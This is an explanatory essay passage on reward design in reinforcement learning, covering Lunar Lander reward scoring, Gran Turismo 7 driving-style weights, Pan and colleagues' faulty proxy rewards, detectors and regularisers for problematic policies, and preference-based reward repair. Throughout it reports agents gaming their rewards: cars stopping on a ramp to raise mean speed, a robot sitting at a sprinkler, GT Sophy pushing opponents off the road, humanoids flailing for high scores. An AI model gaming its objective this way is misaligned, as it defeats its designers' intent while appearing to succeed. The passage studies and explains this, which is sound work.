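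Designer 4's agents probably had the same trouble. That reward subtracts only 2 points for a crash, the same as for firing the main engine for 20 frames.

TAC scores designer 7's reward higher than designer 5's (0.68 against 0.62), although designer 5's was better for training. If the score covers all 148 pairs and none is tied, designer 7's reward matched the expert on 124 pairs and designer 5's on 120. The fuel penalty that stopped designer 7's agent from learning may even be the reason for the higher score, because the expert favoured runs that saved fuel.

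### What the score misses

A low TAC was a sign of a bad reward in this experiment. All three rewards with a TAC below 0.5 have a serious error that shows up when we add up the rewards for a whole run, and none of them produced a landing on the pad. TAC was a poor guide to landing rate for the eight rewards that scored above 0.6. Two of them never produced a landing on the pad, two sometimes did, and four nearly always did. The rank correlation between TAC and landing rate (Kendall's tau-b) is 0.51 for all 11 rewards but only 0.26 for those eight. Even a TAC of 0.80 does not guarantee success, as the cross-entropy fits showed.

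Designer 8's reward is hard to learn from, which TAC does not measure. It rewards only a safe landing, which is close to a plain statement of the task, and its TAC of 0.73 is the fourth highest. But an agent receives nothing until it happens to land, and agents trained on this reward reached the pad in 17% of test runs. They also got the same reward for landing off the pad, which may account for some of the failures.

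Designer 6's reward, by contrast, penalizes crashes too little but still trains agents well. Approaching the pad from the starting height earns 2,820 points and a crash subtracts 1,000, so an agent that flies to the pad and crashes there earns about 1,800. But landing earns about 2,000 more than crashing, and the large distance weight guides the agent towards the pad in every frame. Agents trained with this reward landed on the pad in 99% of test runs.

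A reward may also give its highest return to behaviour that appears in none of the clips, in which case comparing the clips can't show that the reward is wrong. Muslimani and colleagues tested whether a few runs are enough to score a reward in Hungry-Thirsty by scoring 54 rewards on small samples and on a set of 1,200 runs. The average rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.83 for samples of 12 runs and 0.93 for samples of 25.

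That check tests only the effect of the number of runs, because the small samples and the large set came from the same kinds of partly trained agents. Food and water were also in neighbouring corners in every run, so P23's reward, which goes wrong only when they are in opposite corners, might have scored well no matter how many runs were used.

### How much eleven people can show

The difference between 20% and 63% rests on very few people. One of the five people in the group without the score, designer 6, accounted for all of that group's success. The reported p-value of 0.042 is from a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction only. A two-sided test would roughly double it. If one more person in the group without the score had written a reward that always worked, the group's average would have been 40% and the one-sided p-value about 0.2. The participants who saw the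 score also rated themselves slightly more experienced in reward design, at 5.8 out of 7 compared with 5.0.

The lower workload is a little easier to believe, because Muslimani and colleagues found it in both experiments. Part of the reduction may come from people feeling reassured as they watched a number rise, since the questionnaire also asks how successful they felt.

The landing rates also come from a single learning algorithm, and Booth and colleagues' results suggest that another algorithm could have ranked the 11 rewards differently. Designer 7's reward might well produce landings with PPO.

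## Progress, overtaking and collisions in Gran Turismo 7

Most people would agree that the craft in Lunar Lander should land on the pad, but they can disagree about what good driving is in a car race, since a pass that looks bold to one person may look reckless to another. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also fitted reward weights for fast, aggressive and timid driving in Gran Turismo 7, a PlayStation racing game with realistic physics and 552 cars. They then trained agents on each set of weights.

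### What the default reward measures

The default reward is based on GT Sophy's, an agent that Sony AI built for an earlier game in the series. In October 2021, four GT Sophy cars beat a team of four of the world's best players. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) describe GT Sophy's reward as a hand-tuned weighted sum that includes penalties for leaving the course and hitting walls. Muslimani and colleagues relearned three weights and kept the others fixed.

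| Feature | What it measures in each step | Default weight |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Distance gained along the centre line of the track | 1.0 |
| Overtaking | Distance gained on each nearby opponent, added up | 0.5 |
| Collision | Squared difference between the two cars' speeds on contact | −0.5 |

Every completed lap covers the same distance, so without discounting a slow lap earns as much progress reward as a fast one. With discounting, the faster lap earns more. The agent acts ten times a second with γ = 0.9896, so at constant speed the discounted progress reward equals the distance the car covers in about ten seconds. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), which uses language models to write rewards for the game and TAC to screen them, instead averages the reward over the steps of a run, so the progress reward measures average speed.

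Wurman and colleagues added an overtaking feature because an agent rewarded for progress alone learned to follow a fast opponent instead of risking a pass. The feature covers opponents up to 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind, so passing one completely gains 60 metres on it and earns 30 points at the default weight. If the opponent passes back, the agent loses the same amount. They made the bonus symmetric so that the agent couldn't keep earning reward by repeating a loop, as the bicycle did by riding in circles.

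Squaring the speed difference makes the penalty much larger for hard collisions than for light ones. If speeds are in metres per second, the agent loses 2 points for a difference of 2 and 50 points for a difference of 10. The penalty is almost zero when cars touch at equal speed, so this term barely discourages an agent from leaning on a rival until the rival leaves the road. GT Sophy's reward also had a fixed penalty for any contact.

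By these two terms alone, the reward for one pass offsets the penalty for a collision at a speed difference of 28 km/h. Other agents for the same game use different weights. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that drives from camera images and consistently wins from last place against the game's built-in drivers. Its overtaking weight is 3.0, six times as high. Its reward gives the squared speed difference the same weight of 0.5 and subtracts another 6 points for any contact. Under this reward, one pass offsets a collision at a speed difference of 67 km/h.

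### The preferences and the fitted weights

For fast driving, Muslimani and colleagues recorded 56 solo runs by the game's built-in drivers, using 19 cars on the 13.6-kilometre Circuit de la Sarthe. They labelled pairs of runs automatically, preferring the run with the shorter lap time, which gave 1,429 preferences out of 1,540 possible pairs.

The driving-style comparison used 79 races in which an agent started last behind 19 opponents. The agents had trained on slightly different versions of GT Sophy's reward, so they drove differently. Experts watched the videos without seeing any numbers and ranked small groups of runs in the same car from most aggressive to most timid. These rankings produce exactly 118 pairs, the same number as in the published data set, so the timid preferences are almost certainly the aggressive ones reversed.

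They fitted only the progress weight to the lap-time data, and only the overtaking and collision weights to the style data. Each fitted weight had to stay between 0 and 15, so a fit could remove the reward for overtaking but could not penalise it. The table gives the range over six fits with each loss, and lists collision weights as the size of the penalty.

| Style and feature | Default | Soft-TAC fits | Cross-entropy fits |
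|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: progress | 1.0 | 3.94 to 8.20 | 0.47 to 0.51 |
| Fast: TAC | – | 0.97 | 0.965 |
| Aggressive: overtaking | 0.5 | 2.73 to 2.82 | 1.18 to 1.73 |
| Aggressive: collision | 0.5 | 0 to 0.10 | 0 |
| Aggressive: TAC | – | 0.77 | 0.56 to 0.69 |
| Timid: overtaking | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Timid: collision | 0.5 | 2.20 to 4.87 | 0.82 to 1.73 |
| Timid: TAC | – | −0.27 to −0.24 | −0.32 to −0.27 |

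### Why the same lap times gave 0.5 and 7

From the same lap times, cross-entropy produced a progress weight of about 0.5 and Soft-TAC one that averages about 7. The cause is how each loss treats pairs that the reward ranks wrongly. Suppose a reward has a single weight $w$, and the preferred run has $x$ more of the feature than the other run. With α = 1, each pair pulls on the weight during gradient descent with a strength of

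$$\text{cross-entropy: } \frac{x}{1 + e^{wx}} \qquad\qquad \text{Soft-TAC: } \frac{x}{\cosh^2(wx)}$$

A pair with positive $x$ pulls the weight up, and under both cross-entropy and Soft-TAC this pull fades once the reward ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. A pair with negative $x$ pulls the weight down. As the weight grows, this downward pull approaches its maximum under cross-entropy but approaches zero under Soft-TAC.

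In the five-comparison example from the Lunar Lander work, four correctly labelled pairs have $x = 1$ and one mislabelled pair has $x = -2$. Under cross-entropy, the pulls balance at a weight of 0.53, where each correct pair pulls the weight up by 0.37 and the mislabelled one pulls it down by 1.48. Under Soft-TAC, they never balance. After 40 passes through the data, the weight has reached 2.3, where the correct pairs still pull it up by about 0.04 each and the mislabelled one pulls it down by less than 0.001, so it would keep rising for as long as training continued.

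Muslimani and colleagues explain the two progress weights in the same way. The cross-entropy fits all stopped close to 0.5, as expected if the pulls balance there. The Soft-TAC fits ended between 3.94 and 8.20 with the same TAC, so "about 7" probably depends more on when training stopped than on how much progress should count.

The labels came from recorded lap times and contain no careless judgments, so Soft-TAC's tolerance of mislabelled answers is not quite what mattered here. The reward could not fit the misranked pairs, perhaps because a fixed penalty lowered the return of the faster lap.

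### Faster cars from almost the same ranking

The agents trained with the larger progress weight were clearly faster. The table gives averages over all 552 cars. The lap times exclude laps of more than 30 minutes, which count as incomplete. For the Lago Maggiore track, Muslimani and colleagues trained new agents with the weights they had fitted on Sarthe.

| Progress weight | Lap time, Sarthe | Incomplete laps, Sarthe | Lap time, Maggiore |
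|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.5 (cross-entropy) | 277.7 s | 11.0 | 137.4 s |
| 1.0 (default) | 276.0 s | 5.0 | 136.3 s |
| About 7 (Soft-TAC) | 270.7 s | 1.2 | 135.9 s |

The default reward ranked laps well, so bad ranking does not explain why it was slower. Each set of fitted weights misranks at most about 25 of the 1,429 pairs. For any pair, the difference in return changes linearly with the progress weight, so a pair ranked correctly at 0.5 and 7 is also ranked correctly at the default weight of 1.0. The default can therefore misrank at most about 50 pairs, which puts its TAC at 0.93 or higher.

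The agent probably gets faster because raising the progress weight from 1 to 7 makes every penalty count for a seventh as much relative to progress, so the agent can take more risks at the edge of the track. The learning algorithm, a variant of SAC, also gives the agent a small fixed bonus for varying its actions. Larger rewards make that bonus matter less, which could also explain the gain in speed. Multiplying all the default weights by seven would separate the two explanations, because it would shrink the bonus relative to the rewards without changing the trade-offs between progress and the penalties.

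### What aggressive and timid cars did

Each agent again raced three laps against 19 built-in drivers, starting last. Final places are numbered from 0 for the winner to 19 for last.

| Reward and style | Overtaking attempts | Collisions | Off-track instances | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, aggressive | 4.0 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 16.0 |
| Cross-entropy, aggressive | 3.6 | 19.0 | 3.9 | 16.6 |
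| Soft-TAC, aggressive | 4.0 | 24.1 | 7.9 | 16.6 |
| Default, timid | 2.7 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 17.0 |
| Cross-entropy, timid | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 17.5 |
| Soft-TAC, timid | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 18.2 |

The default reward appears twice because Muslimani and colleagues saved many versions of each agent during training and reported the most aggressive and the most timid. This selection alone more than doubles the default's collisions, from 4.4 to 9.3, so rewards can be compared fairly only within one style.

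With the aggressive Soft-TAC weights, agents collided and drove off track more often. They did not attempt more passes, even though the overtaking weight was more than five times the default, and they finished slightly further back. The collision penalty is so small that the reward for one pass typically offsets the penalty for a crash at about 175 km/h. Cross-entropy also removed the collision penalty, and the difference in collisions between the two losses is within the margin of error.

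The overtaking feature probably causes the extra off-track driving, because it adds up the distance gained on every nearby car. With five opponents in range, each metre gained by cutting a corner earns about 14 overtaking points under the Soft-TAC weights, compared with 2.5 under the default. Wurman and colleagues had encountered this problem with GT Sophy, and turned off the passing bonus in two tight sections of Sarthe to discourage corner-cutting.

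Timid Soft-TAC agents were more careful than the default on every measure, by statistically significant margins. They were also more careful than the cross-entropy agents, but those differences fall just short of significance.

### A best fit that is worse than guessing

The timid weights produced timid driving even though they rank the experts' pairs badly. A TAC of −0.27 means the reward misranks about 75 of the 118 pairs, whereas random guessing would misrank about 59. Several possible reasons follow, all inferred from the published weights.

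The limits on the weights are probably the main reason the timid preferences were fitted poorly. All twelve timid fits set the overtaking weight to exactly 0, the lowest value allowed, which suggests that a negative weight would have fitted better. If the timid preferences are the aggressive ones reversed, flipping the sign of every weight in the aggressive Soft-TAC reward, including the fixed ones, would give a TAC of 0.77 on the timid pairs. The features can therefore express most of the timid ranking. But the flipped reward would also penalise progress, so training on it would not encourage a car to race.

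With overtaking weighted at 0 and a modest collision penalty, the remaining terms, whose weights are fixed, still give the higher reward to the more aggressive run in about two-thirds of the pairs. The fixed progress reward may well be responsible, because a car that gets past slower traffic covers more ground early in the race. A larger collision penalty helps a little, since the fit with the highest penalty, 4.87, also has the highest TAC, but that penalty is still far below the limit of 15. Soft-TAC may have stopped short of the limit because pairs that the reward misranks by a wide margin have little effect on the weights, even when they are the majority.

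A missing feature could also contribute. Muslimani and colleagues describe timid driving partly as keeping a distance from other cars, which neither fitted feature measures directly. The collision feature is zero whether a car stays well back or follows a metre behind without touching.

If the best fit with unconstrained weights still misranks many pairs, either the judgments are inconsistent or people are responding to something the features do not capture. The timid fit is only weak evidence of this, because its weights were constrained. Refitting with all the weights unconstrained, including the progress weight, would be an easy check before looking for features to add.

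GT Sophy's collision penalties are a clearer case. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) explains that the agent could detect contact with another car but not who was to blame. A penalty for contact alone, whatever its weight, treats the car that causes a collision the same as the car it hits. The team wanted to train a classifier to assign blame but had too few labelled collisions. It then wrote rules for fault by hand, and the agents found ways to hit opponents without triggering them. In a test about a week before their first public race, the agents pushed opponents out of the way. To fix this, the team used a small penalty for any contact and larger ones for rear-ending and for collisions that the agent had probably caused.

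### A wrong default or a different taste

The style experiments cannot show that the default reward was wrong. If the timid preferences are the aggressive ones reversed, any reward that agrees with one set disagrees with the other to the same degree, so a designer has to choose which set the reward should follow.

GT Sophy's designers wanted an agent that would win without breaking racing etiquette, and they had already rejected rewards that made it too aggressive or too timid. When Wurman and colleagues removed parts of the collision penalty, test drivers and race officials judged the driving much too unsportsmanlike. When they only raised the penalty for any contact, the agent became very timid on Sarthe. Sony AI reports that with very large penalties, the car pulled over, waited for the others to pass and then drove on alone. The aggressive fit barely penalizes collisions, so it would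 be the misspecified reward by the designers' standard.

Time trials are less a matter of taste, because lap time is the only measure of success. On Sarthe, the default reward fell short by about five seconds a lap, even though it ranked at least 96% of the recorded pairs correctly. A designer who had checked only that ranking would have had little reason to change the reward.

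## Traffic, epidemic and glucose rewards that fail as agents improve

In Gran Turismo 7, the default reward made an agent a few seconds a lap slower. Pan and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether errors in a reward do more harm as the agent gets better at maximising it. They wrote a true reward for each of several tasks, trained agents on faulty proxies, and recorded the true and proxy returns as they made the agents more capable. They mostly did this by using larger neural networks, but they also varied the training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the noise in its observations.

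### Nine proxies in four simulators

The traffic agent controls a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers, where a ramp joins a motorway or at a bottleneck. The epidemic agent sets the level of COVID-19 restrictions, and the glucose agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The last task is Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane up a river.

| Task | What the proxy gets wrong | Kind of error | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
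|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, merge | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic, bottleneck | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic, merge | Counts mean speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic, merge | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No |
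| Epidemic | Leaves out political cost | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Glucose | Counts health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes, gradually |
| Riverraid | Penalises movement too little | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Rewards survival without shooting instead of points | Ontological | No |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, including three of the four ontological ones but only one of the four misweighted ones. Pan and colleagues built the proxies themselves, so these counts are not an estimate of how often real rewards fail.

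The true reward in the glucose task reflects the priorities of a patient who can't afford the safest treatment. Larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit for low blood sugar at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. The larger networks' extra insulin cost more than the visits they prevented would have. Someone with good insurance might still consider the treatment an improvement because it lowered health risk.

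In the epidemic task, the larger network tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, which the proxy rewarded. But a government that imposes restrictions before people see many infections may lose political support, and the proxy had no term for that.

### The closed on-ramp

At the merge, the true reward penalises long commutes and hard acceleration. One proxy replaces commute time with the mean speed of all vehicles, which seems reasonable because commutes are shorter when traffic moves faster.

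Agents with small networks merged their cars onto the motorway, and the traffic there slowed slightly to let them in. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged, so the passengers in those cars never arrived. Mean speed still rose, because the cars on the motorway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to slow down.

We can see how the two measures come apart with some invented numbers. Suppose there are 45 cars on the motorway and 5 on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge, all 50 cars average 20 metres per second. If they stop, the other 45 drive at 25, and the mean speed is

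$$\frac{45 \times 25 + 5 \times 0}{50} = 22.5$$

The proxy reward is therefore higher when the ramp is closed. When cars merge, each of the 50 takes 50 seconds to travel one kilometre. When the ramp is closed, 45 cars take 40 seconds each while the other five wait on the ramp. After five minutes, the average for all 50 cars is 66 seconds, and it rises by 6 seconds with each further minute.

A stopped car has a speed of zero, so waiting longer doesn't lower the mean speed any further, but its commute time keeps growing. With these speeds, closing the ramp raises mean speed whenever fewer than a fifth of the cars are on it.

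*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) measured the harm from optimizing mean speed on the same task. A policy that imitates human driving had a true reward of −2,280. An agent trained on mean speed scored −57,380, about 25 times worse than the imitation policy, and one trained on the true reward scored −930.

Stopping on the ramp has the higher proxy return, so an agent that optimises the proxy well enough should learn to do it. Only the larger networks did, though parking a car hardly requires a large network. A likely obstacle is that an agent drifting towards stopping would at first lose reward, because a car that slows down on the ramp and merges late holds up the motorway more than one that merges at speed. This would also explain why the behaviour changed suddenly, though the experiment doesn't test it.

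Sudden changes make testing less informative. Someone who tested only small networks at the merge would have seen cars merging normally. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes a similar pattern in results from other work, where the proxy and true returns can rise together at first, until the true return collapses while the proxy return keeps rising.

### Why some wrong weights did no harm

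One proxy for the same merge penalises acceleration too little but is harmless. Suppose the true reward subtracts 1 point per second of commuting and 1 per hard acceleration, while the proxy subtracts only 0.1 per hard acceleration. A smooth drive takes 60 seconds with 5 hard accelerations, and a jerky one takes 63 seconds with 20. The smooth drive scores −65 against −83 on the true reward, and −60.5 against −65 on the proxy. Because the smooth drive is both faster and has fewer hard accelerations, it scores higher under any pair of penalties.

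In the simulator, an agent that shortens commutes probably has to drive smoothly anyway, because cars that brake and accelerate hard cause stop-and-go waves that delay everyone behind them.

Lane changes at the bottleneck are different if they get a car through sooner. Suppose eight lane changes save 3 seconds, or 0.375 seconds each. They aren't worth making at the true penalty of 1 point per lane change, but they are at a penalty of 0.1. As with the price of an hour in the flight-booking example, the wrong weight matters only if the agent can make a trade at a rate between the wrong weight and the right one.

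Pan and colleagues also found that agents did not exploit proxies that were highly correlated with the true reward. But the correlation depends on the behaviour used to measure it. Laidlaw and colleagues show that mean speed and commute time are also clearly correlated in ordinary driving. The correlation breaks down once cars stop indefinitely on the ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do.

"No" in the table means only that larger networks did not make the true reward worse. In a later part of the study, Pan and colleagues labelled seven of ten policies trained on the acceleration proxy as problematic. With the misweighted Riverraid proxy, the true reward did not fall as networks grew, but it did fall when agents trained for longer.

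The other Riverraid proxy rewards the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, although the game gives points for shooting things. The proxy was still harmless because larger networks steered better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints, but its designers could hardly have relied on this. Some agents also found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level, where it survives without firing.

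### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

If testing weaker agents gives no warning, a designer might still catch the change by comparing each new policy with one already known to behave acceptably. Pan and colleagues turned this into a detection task called Polynomaly, in which a detector takes a trusted policy and an unknown one and classifies the unknown one as problematic or not.

The detectors measure how differently the two policies choose actions. One averages the Jensen-Shannon divergence and another averages the Hellinger distance, both standard measures of how far apart two probability distributions are. A third uses the range of the Hellinger distance. The table gives each detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

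| Policies trained on | Average Jensen-Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, acceleration | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed near the merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, mean speed | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, lane changes | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, no political cost | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector performs close to chance on at least one task. The two averages barely work for the closed on-ramp. The range does best there and in the epidemic, but worst on the scope error. A designer who didn't already know the fault couldn't tell which detector to use.

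The better scores are also less impressive than they look. The acceleration task has seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which makes 21 pairs, so 81% means 17 pairs in the right order. Pan and colleagues also report the F1 score, which combines the share of problematic policies caught with the share of alarms that are correct. At their best thresholds, all three detectors reach 0.824 on this task, the same score as flagging all ten policies.

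A more basic weakness of comparing actions is that it can miss small differences whose effects add up. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with the glucose task, swapping the two rewards so that cost is the proxy and health the true reward. An agent trained on cost gives slightly less insulin than the trusted policy at each step. The two policies' actions look almost the same, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Comparing the states that the policies visit reveals the difference.

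Laidlaw and colleagues use the comparison during training instead of as an alarm. The agent maximises

$$J(\pi) - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2}$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected proxy return, $\chi^2$ measures how far the states and actions it visits depart from those of the trusted policy, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They prove that the true reward must improve if the proxy return rises by more than $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, counted in standard deviations of the proxy reward under the trusted policy. Here $r$ is the correlation between the two rewards under that policy. With $r = 0.8$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, for example, the proxy return has to rise by more than 0.6 standard deviations.

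The table gives the true reward in each task. The last column is a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (trusted policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, with actions kept close | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, with visited states and actions kept close | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
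| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevent the collapse. Keeping visited states close also recovers more than 80% of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose, but only about 11% in the epidemic task. These results are for the best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues could identify because they knew the true reward, something a designer usually doesn't know.

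Sometimes no penalty strength makes the desired policy score highest. Suppose the trusted policy has a proxy return of 5, the desired policy 8 and an exploit 20. The desired policy is 2 units away from the trusted one, and the exploit is 4 units away. The desired policy then beats the trusted one only if the penalty is below 1.5 per unit, and beats the exploit only if it is above 6. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) looked for a workable strength in several grid worlds, including a tomato one, and in many cases found none.

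### Repairing the proxy

An agent that stays close to a poor trusted policy will also perform poorly. Preference-Based Reward Repair, a method by Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, uses a trusted policy only for comparison. It learns from preferences how to correct a hand-written proxy reward. The correction, $g$, is a neural network that can raise or lower the reward for any transition between states.

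In each round of the repair, an agent trains on the current reward. The labeller then compares this agent's runs with runs by the reference policy, and the method refits $g$ to all the answers so far. The traffic reference policy only imitates a few demonstrations of human-like driving, and the epidemic one only imitates real governments.

These pairs are informative because one side always shows what the current reward encourages. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an example with $n$ actions, where the proxy overrates one bad action and ranks the best action second. A single preference between the overrated action and the reference exposes the error, and the agent switches to the best action. With random pairs, it takes $n/2$ preferences on average just to include the overrated action.

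Preferences alone don't determine which transitions to correct. Suppose the proxy gives the agent's run 90 points and the reference run 3, and the labeller prefers the reference. The fit could take points from the first run or add them to the second. The loss therefore has two terms besides the usual cross-entropy:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \,\text{avg}\big[g(A)^2 + g(B)^2\big] + \lambda_2 \,\text{avg}\big[g(\text{preferred run})^2\big]$$

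Here $g$ is the discounted sum of a run's corrections. The first average covers pairs that the original proxy ranks correctly, and discourages any correction to either run. The second covers pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly, and discourages raising the preferred run's reward, so the fit mostly lowers the other run's reward. This suits proxies that reward bad behaviour too highly, as in the boat race. Both terms weaken as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so strong evidence can still override them.

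### Tomatoes and a sprinkler

The tomato grid world comes from the same collection of test environments as the miniature boat race. In the version that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use, a robot has 100 steps to water nine tomatoes, and the true reward counts only the first visit to each. One square holds a sprinkler, and from there all the tomatoes look watered. The proxy rewards tomatoes that look watered, so the best policy under it is to walk to the sprinkler and stay there.

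Learning a reward from scratch avoids the sprinkler but can introduce a different fault. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that, after 1,800 preferences, the from-scratch method's data included many pairs in which the better run visited more tomatoes. The method learned to reward the robot every time it entered a tomato square, including squares it had already watered. The robot then stayed on one tomato. If each entry earns 1 point, visiting all nine plants once earns 9 points, while staying on one can earn nearly 100.

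The learned reward had the same flaw as the rewards some practitioners wrote for Hungry-Thirsty, which rewarded the agent for standing at the water. Adding more preferences did not reliably improve performance either. It rose and fell from round to round because small changes in the learned reward produced large changes in what the robot did.

Other versions of the method show why the repair needs both the reference runs and the extra loss terms. One version learned a correction but compared the agent's runs only with each other. All the runs headed for the sprinkler, and the labeller preferred runs that passed more of the three tomatoes on the way. The correction raised the reward around those three tomatoes, and the robot never explored the rest of the garden.

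Another version compared the agent with the reference policy but used only cross-entropy. The reference policy waters just three tomatoes, but early on this was usually better than what the agent did. The fitted reward was therefore high for the reference policy's moves, so the agent learned to copy them and left the tomatoes on the far side dry.

### How many preferences the repair needed

Each round takes the same number of runs from the agent and the reference policy and compares every agent run with every reference run, so 19 runs from each give 361 preferences.

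| Task | Preferences per round | Total after two rounds | Result against learning from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 361 | 722 | Better |
| Traffic | 361 | 722 | About equal |
| Glucose | 1,521 | 3,042 | Better |
| Epidemic | 6,241 | 12,482 | Better |

In later rounds, learning from scratch sometimes caught up with the repair, but it was less stable in the tomato, traffic and epidemic tasks. In a repeat with nine runs of each method, the repair had a statistically significant lead at some stage in every task except traffic.

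The totals are still large compared with the 148 comparisons used for the Lunar Lander weights. No person made the comparisons in these totals, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated the labeller from the true reward with the Bradley-Terry model. A real labeller could make fewer comparisons, since 361 pairs involve only 38 runs, which anyone with consistent preferences could rank in at most about 165 comparisons. But real labellers also make mistakes. In the tomato world, results got worse when the simulated labeller was noisier, so that its accuracy on a pair it had judged correctly 90% of the time fell to 75%.

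The proxy reward has to contain some useful information for the repair to work well. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the designer's reward with a random neural network, the repair did not reach near-optimal performance in the tomato world. They suggest learning from scratch when the proxy is this uninformative. The reference policy matters less, since a randomly initialised one worked about as well as the default.

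The repair can also stop too early. Once the agent reliably beats the reference policy, every new comparison agrees with the reward, so there is no reason to change it, even if a better policy exists. The method can optionally compare other pairs of policies when this might happen, but the experiments did not use that option.

A repaired reward can also fail under stronger optimisation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new agents on the repaired rewards for longer than they had trained agents during the repair. Performance held steady or improved in the traffic and epidemic tasks, but in the glucose task the patient's health eventually got worse. They therefore advise training new agents for only as long as agents were trained during the repair.

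## Humanoid and care-robot benchmarks that score well for bad behaviour

Pan and colleagues made their rewards faulty on purpose, but the rewards that come with robotics benchmarks are supposed to be right, since researchers use them to decide which methods work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, introduced a framework called BIRD that trains robots on four suites of benchmark tasks. Two of the researchers then watched videos of the trained robots. Some of the high-scoring robots flailed instead of walking, and one that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons.

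### Rewards written by a language model

BIRD compares methods in which a language model designs the reward. The model reads a description of the task, often with the simulator's source code, and writes several candidate rewards as short programs. An agent trains on each one. The method then scores the trained agents and keeps the best reward. The model sees that reward, along with information about the training run, and writes the next batch. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this loop, which automates the trial and error that most designers do by hand. In one batch of eight Eureka rewards for pressing a button, the best trained an agent that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst trained an agent that never succeeded.

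The language model is never shown the benchmark's own environment reward, called the reference reward in the study. But on the humanoid and care tasks, five of the seven methods tested ranked their candidates by the reference reward the trained robots earned. A candidate that leads a robot to exploit a fault in the reference reward can therefore rank first in its round.

Further rounds did not make the written rewards more like the reference reward. The researchers checked this for four methods on simpler tasks, using a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. This distance is 0 for rewards with the same optimal policies and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. On ten tabletop tasks, it averaged between 0.2 and 0.3 and rose slightly over five rounds. It had almost no correlation with how well the trained agents did. The loop seems to find rewards that train agents to score well, so its results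 depend on what the score measures.

### High scores for walking and crawling

*HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sets 27 tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. BIRD uses two of them, walking at 1 metre per second and crawling through a tunnel at the same speed. Of 67 learned policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the reference reward, which is probably the 700-point return that counts as success. The raters judged all 9 unnatural, giving them at most 2 on a five-point scale for how closely the movement matched what they expected.

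Nine out of nine is less striking than it sounds, because the raters disliked nearly everything the humanoids did. Of their 73 naturalness ratings for these tasks, 70 were the lowest possible. The formula for the reward is better evidence of what went wrong. For walking, the robot's reward at each step is a product of four terms:

$$r = \text{height} \times \text{upright} \times \text{effort} \times \text{speed}$$

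| Term | Equals 1 when | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Height | The head is at least 1.65 metres up | Falls off over the next 0.41 metres down |
| Upright | The torso is within 26° of vertical | Reaches its minimum only when the torso is upside down |
| Effort | The motors exert no effort | Never falls below 0.8 |
| Speed | The robot moves forward at 1 metre per second or faster | Falls off as the robot slows to a standstill |

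Multiplying the terms prevents some of the bad trade-offs that a weighted sum allows. For example, a robot lying on the ground earns little, however fast it slides. But none of the terms depends on how the robot moves its legs or arms, so hopping on both feet can earn as much as walking.

Frantic movement also loses little reward. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds, and a return above 700 counts as success. A robot that stays tall, upright and fast enough can reach 800 with its motors straining throughout. A calm walk can score higher, at nearly 1,000, but so can a calm hop.

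Engineers training a controller for a real two-legged robot had the same problem. When they rewarded it only for matching a commanded speed and direction, it learned to hop. It learned to walk when they added a reward for having exactly one foot on the ground.

The crawling reward is closer to a weighted sum:

$$r = \text{tunnel} \times (0.1\,\text{effort} + 0.25\,\text{height} + 0.25\,\text{orientation} + 0.4\,\text{speed})$$

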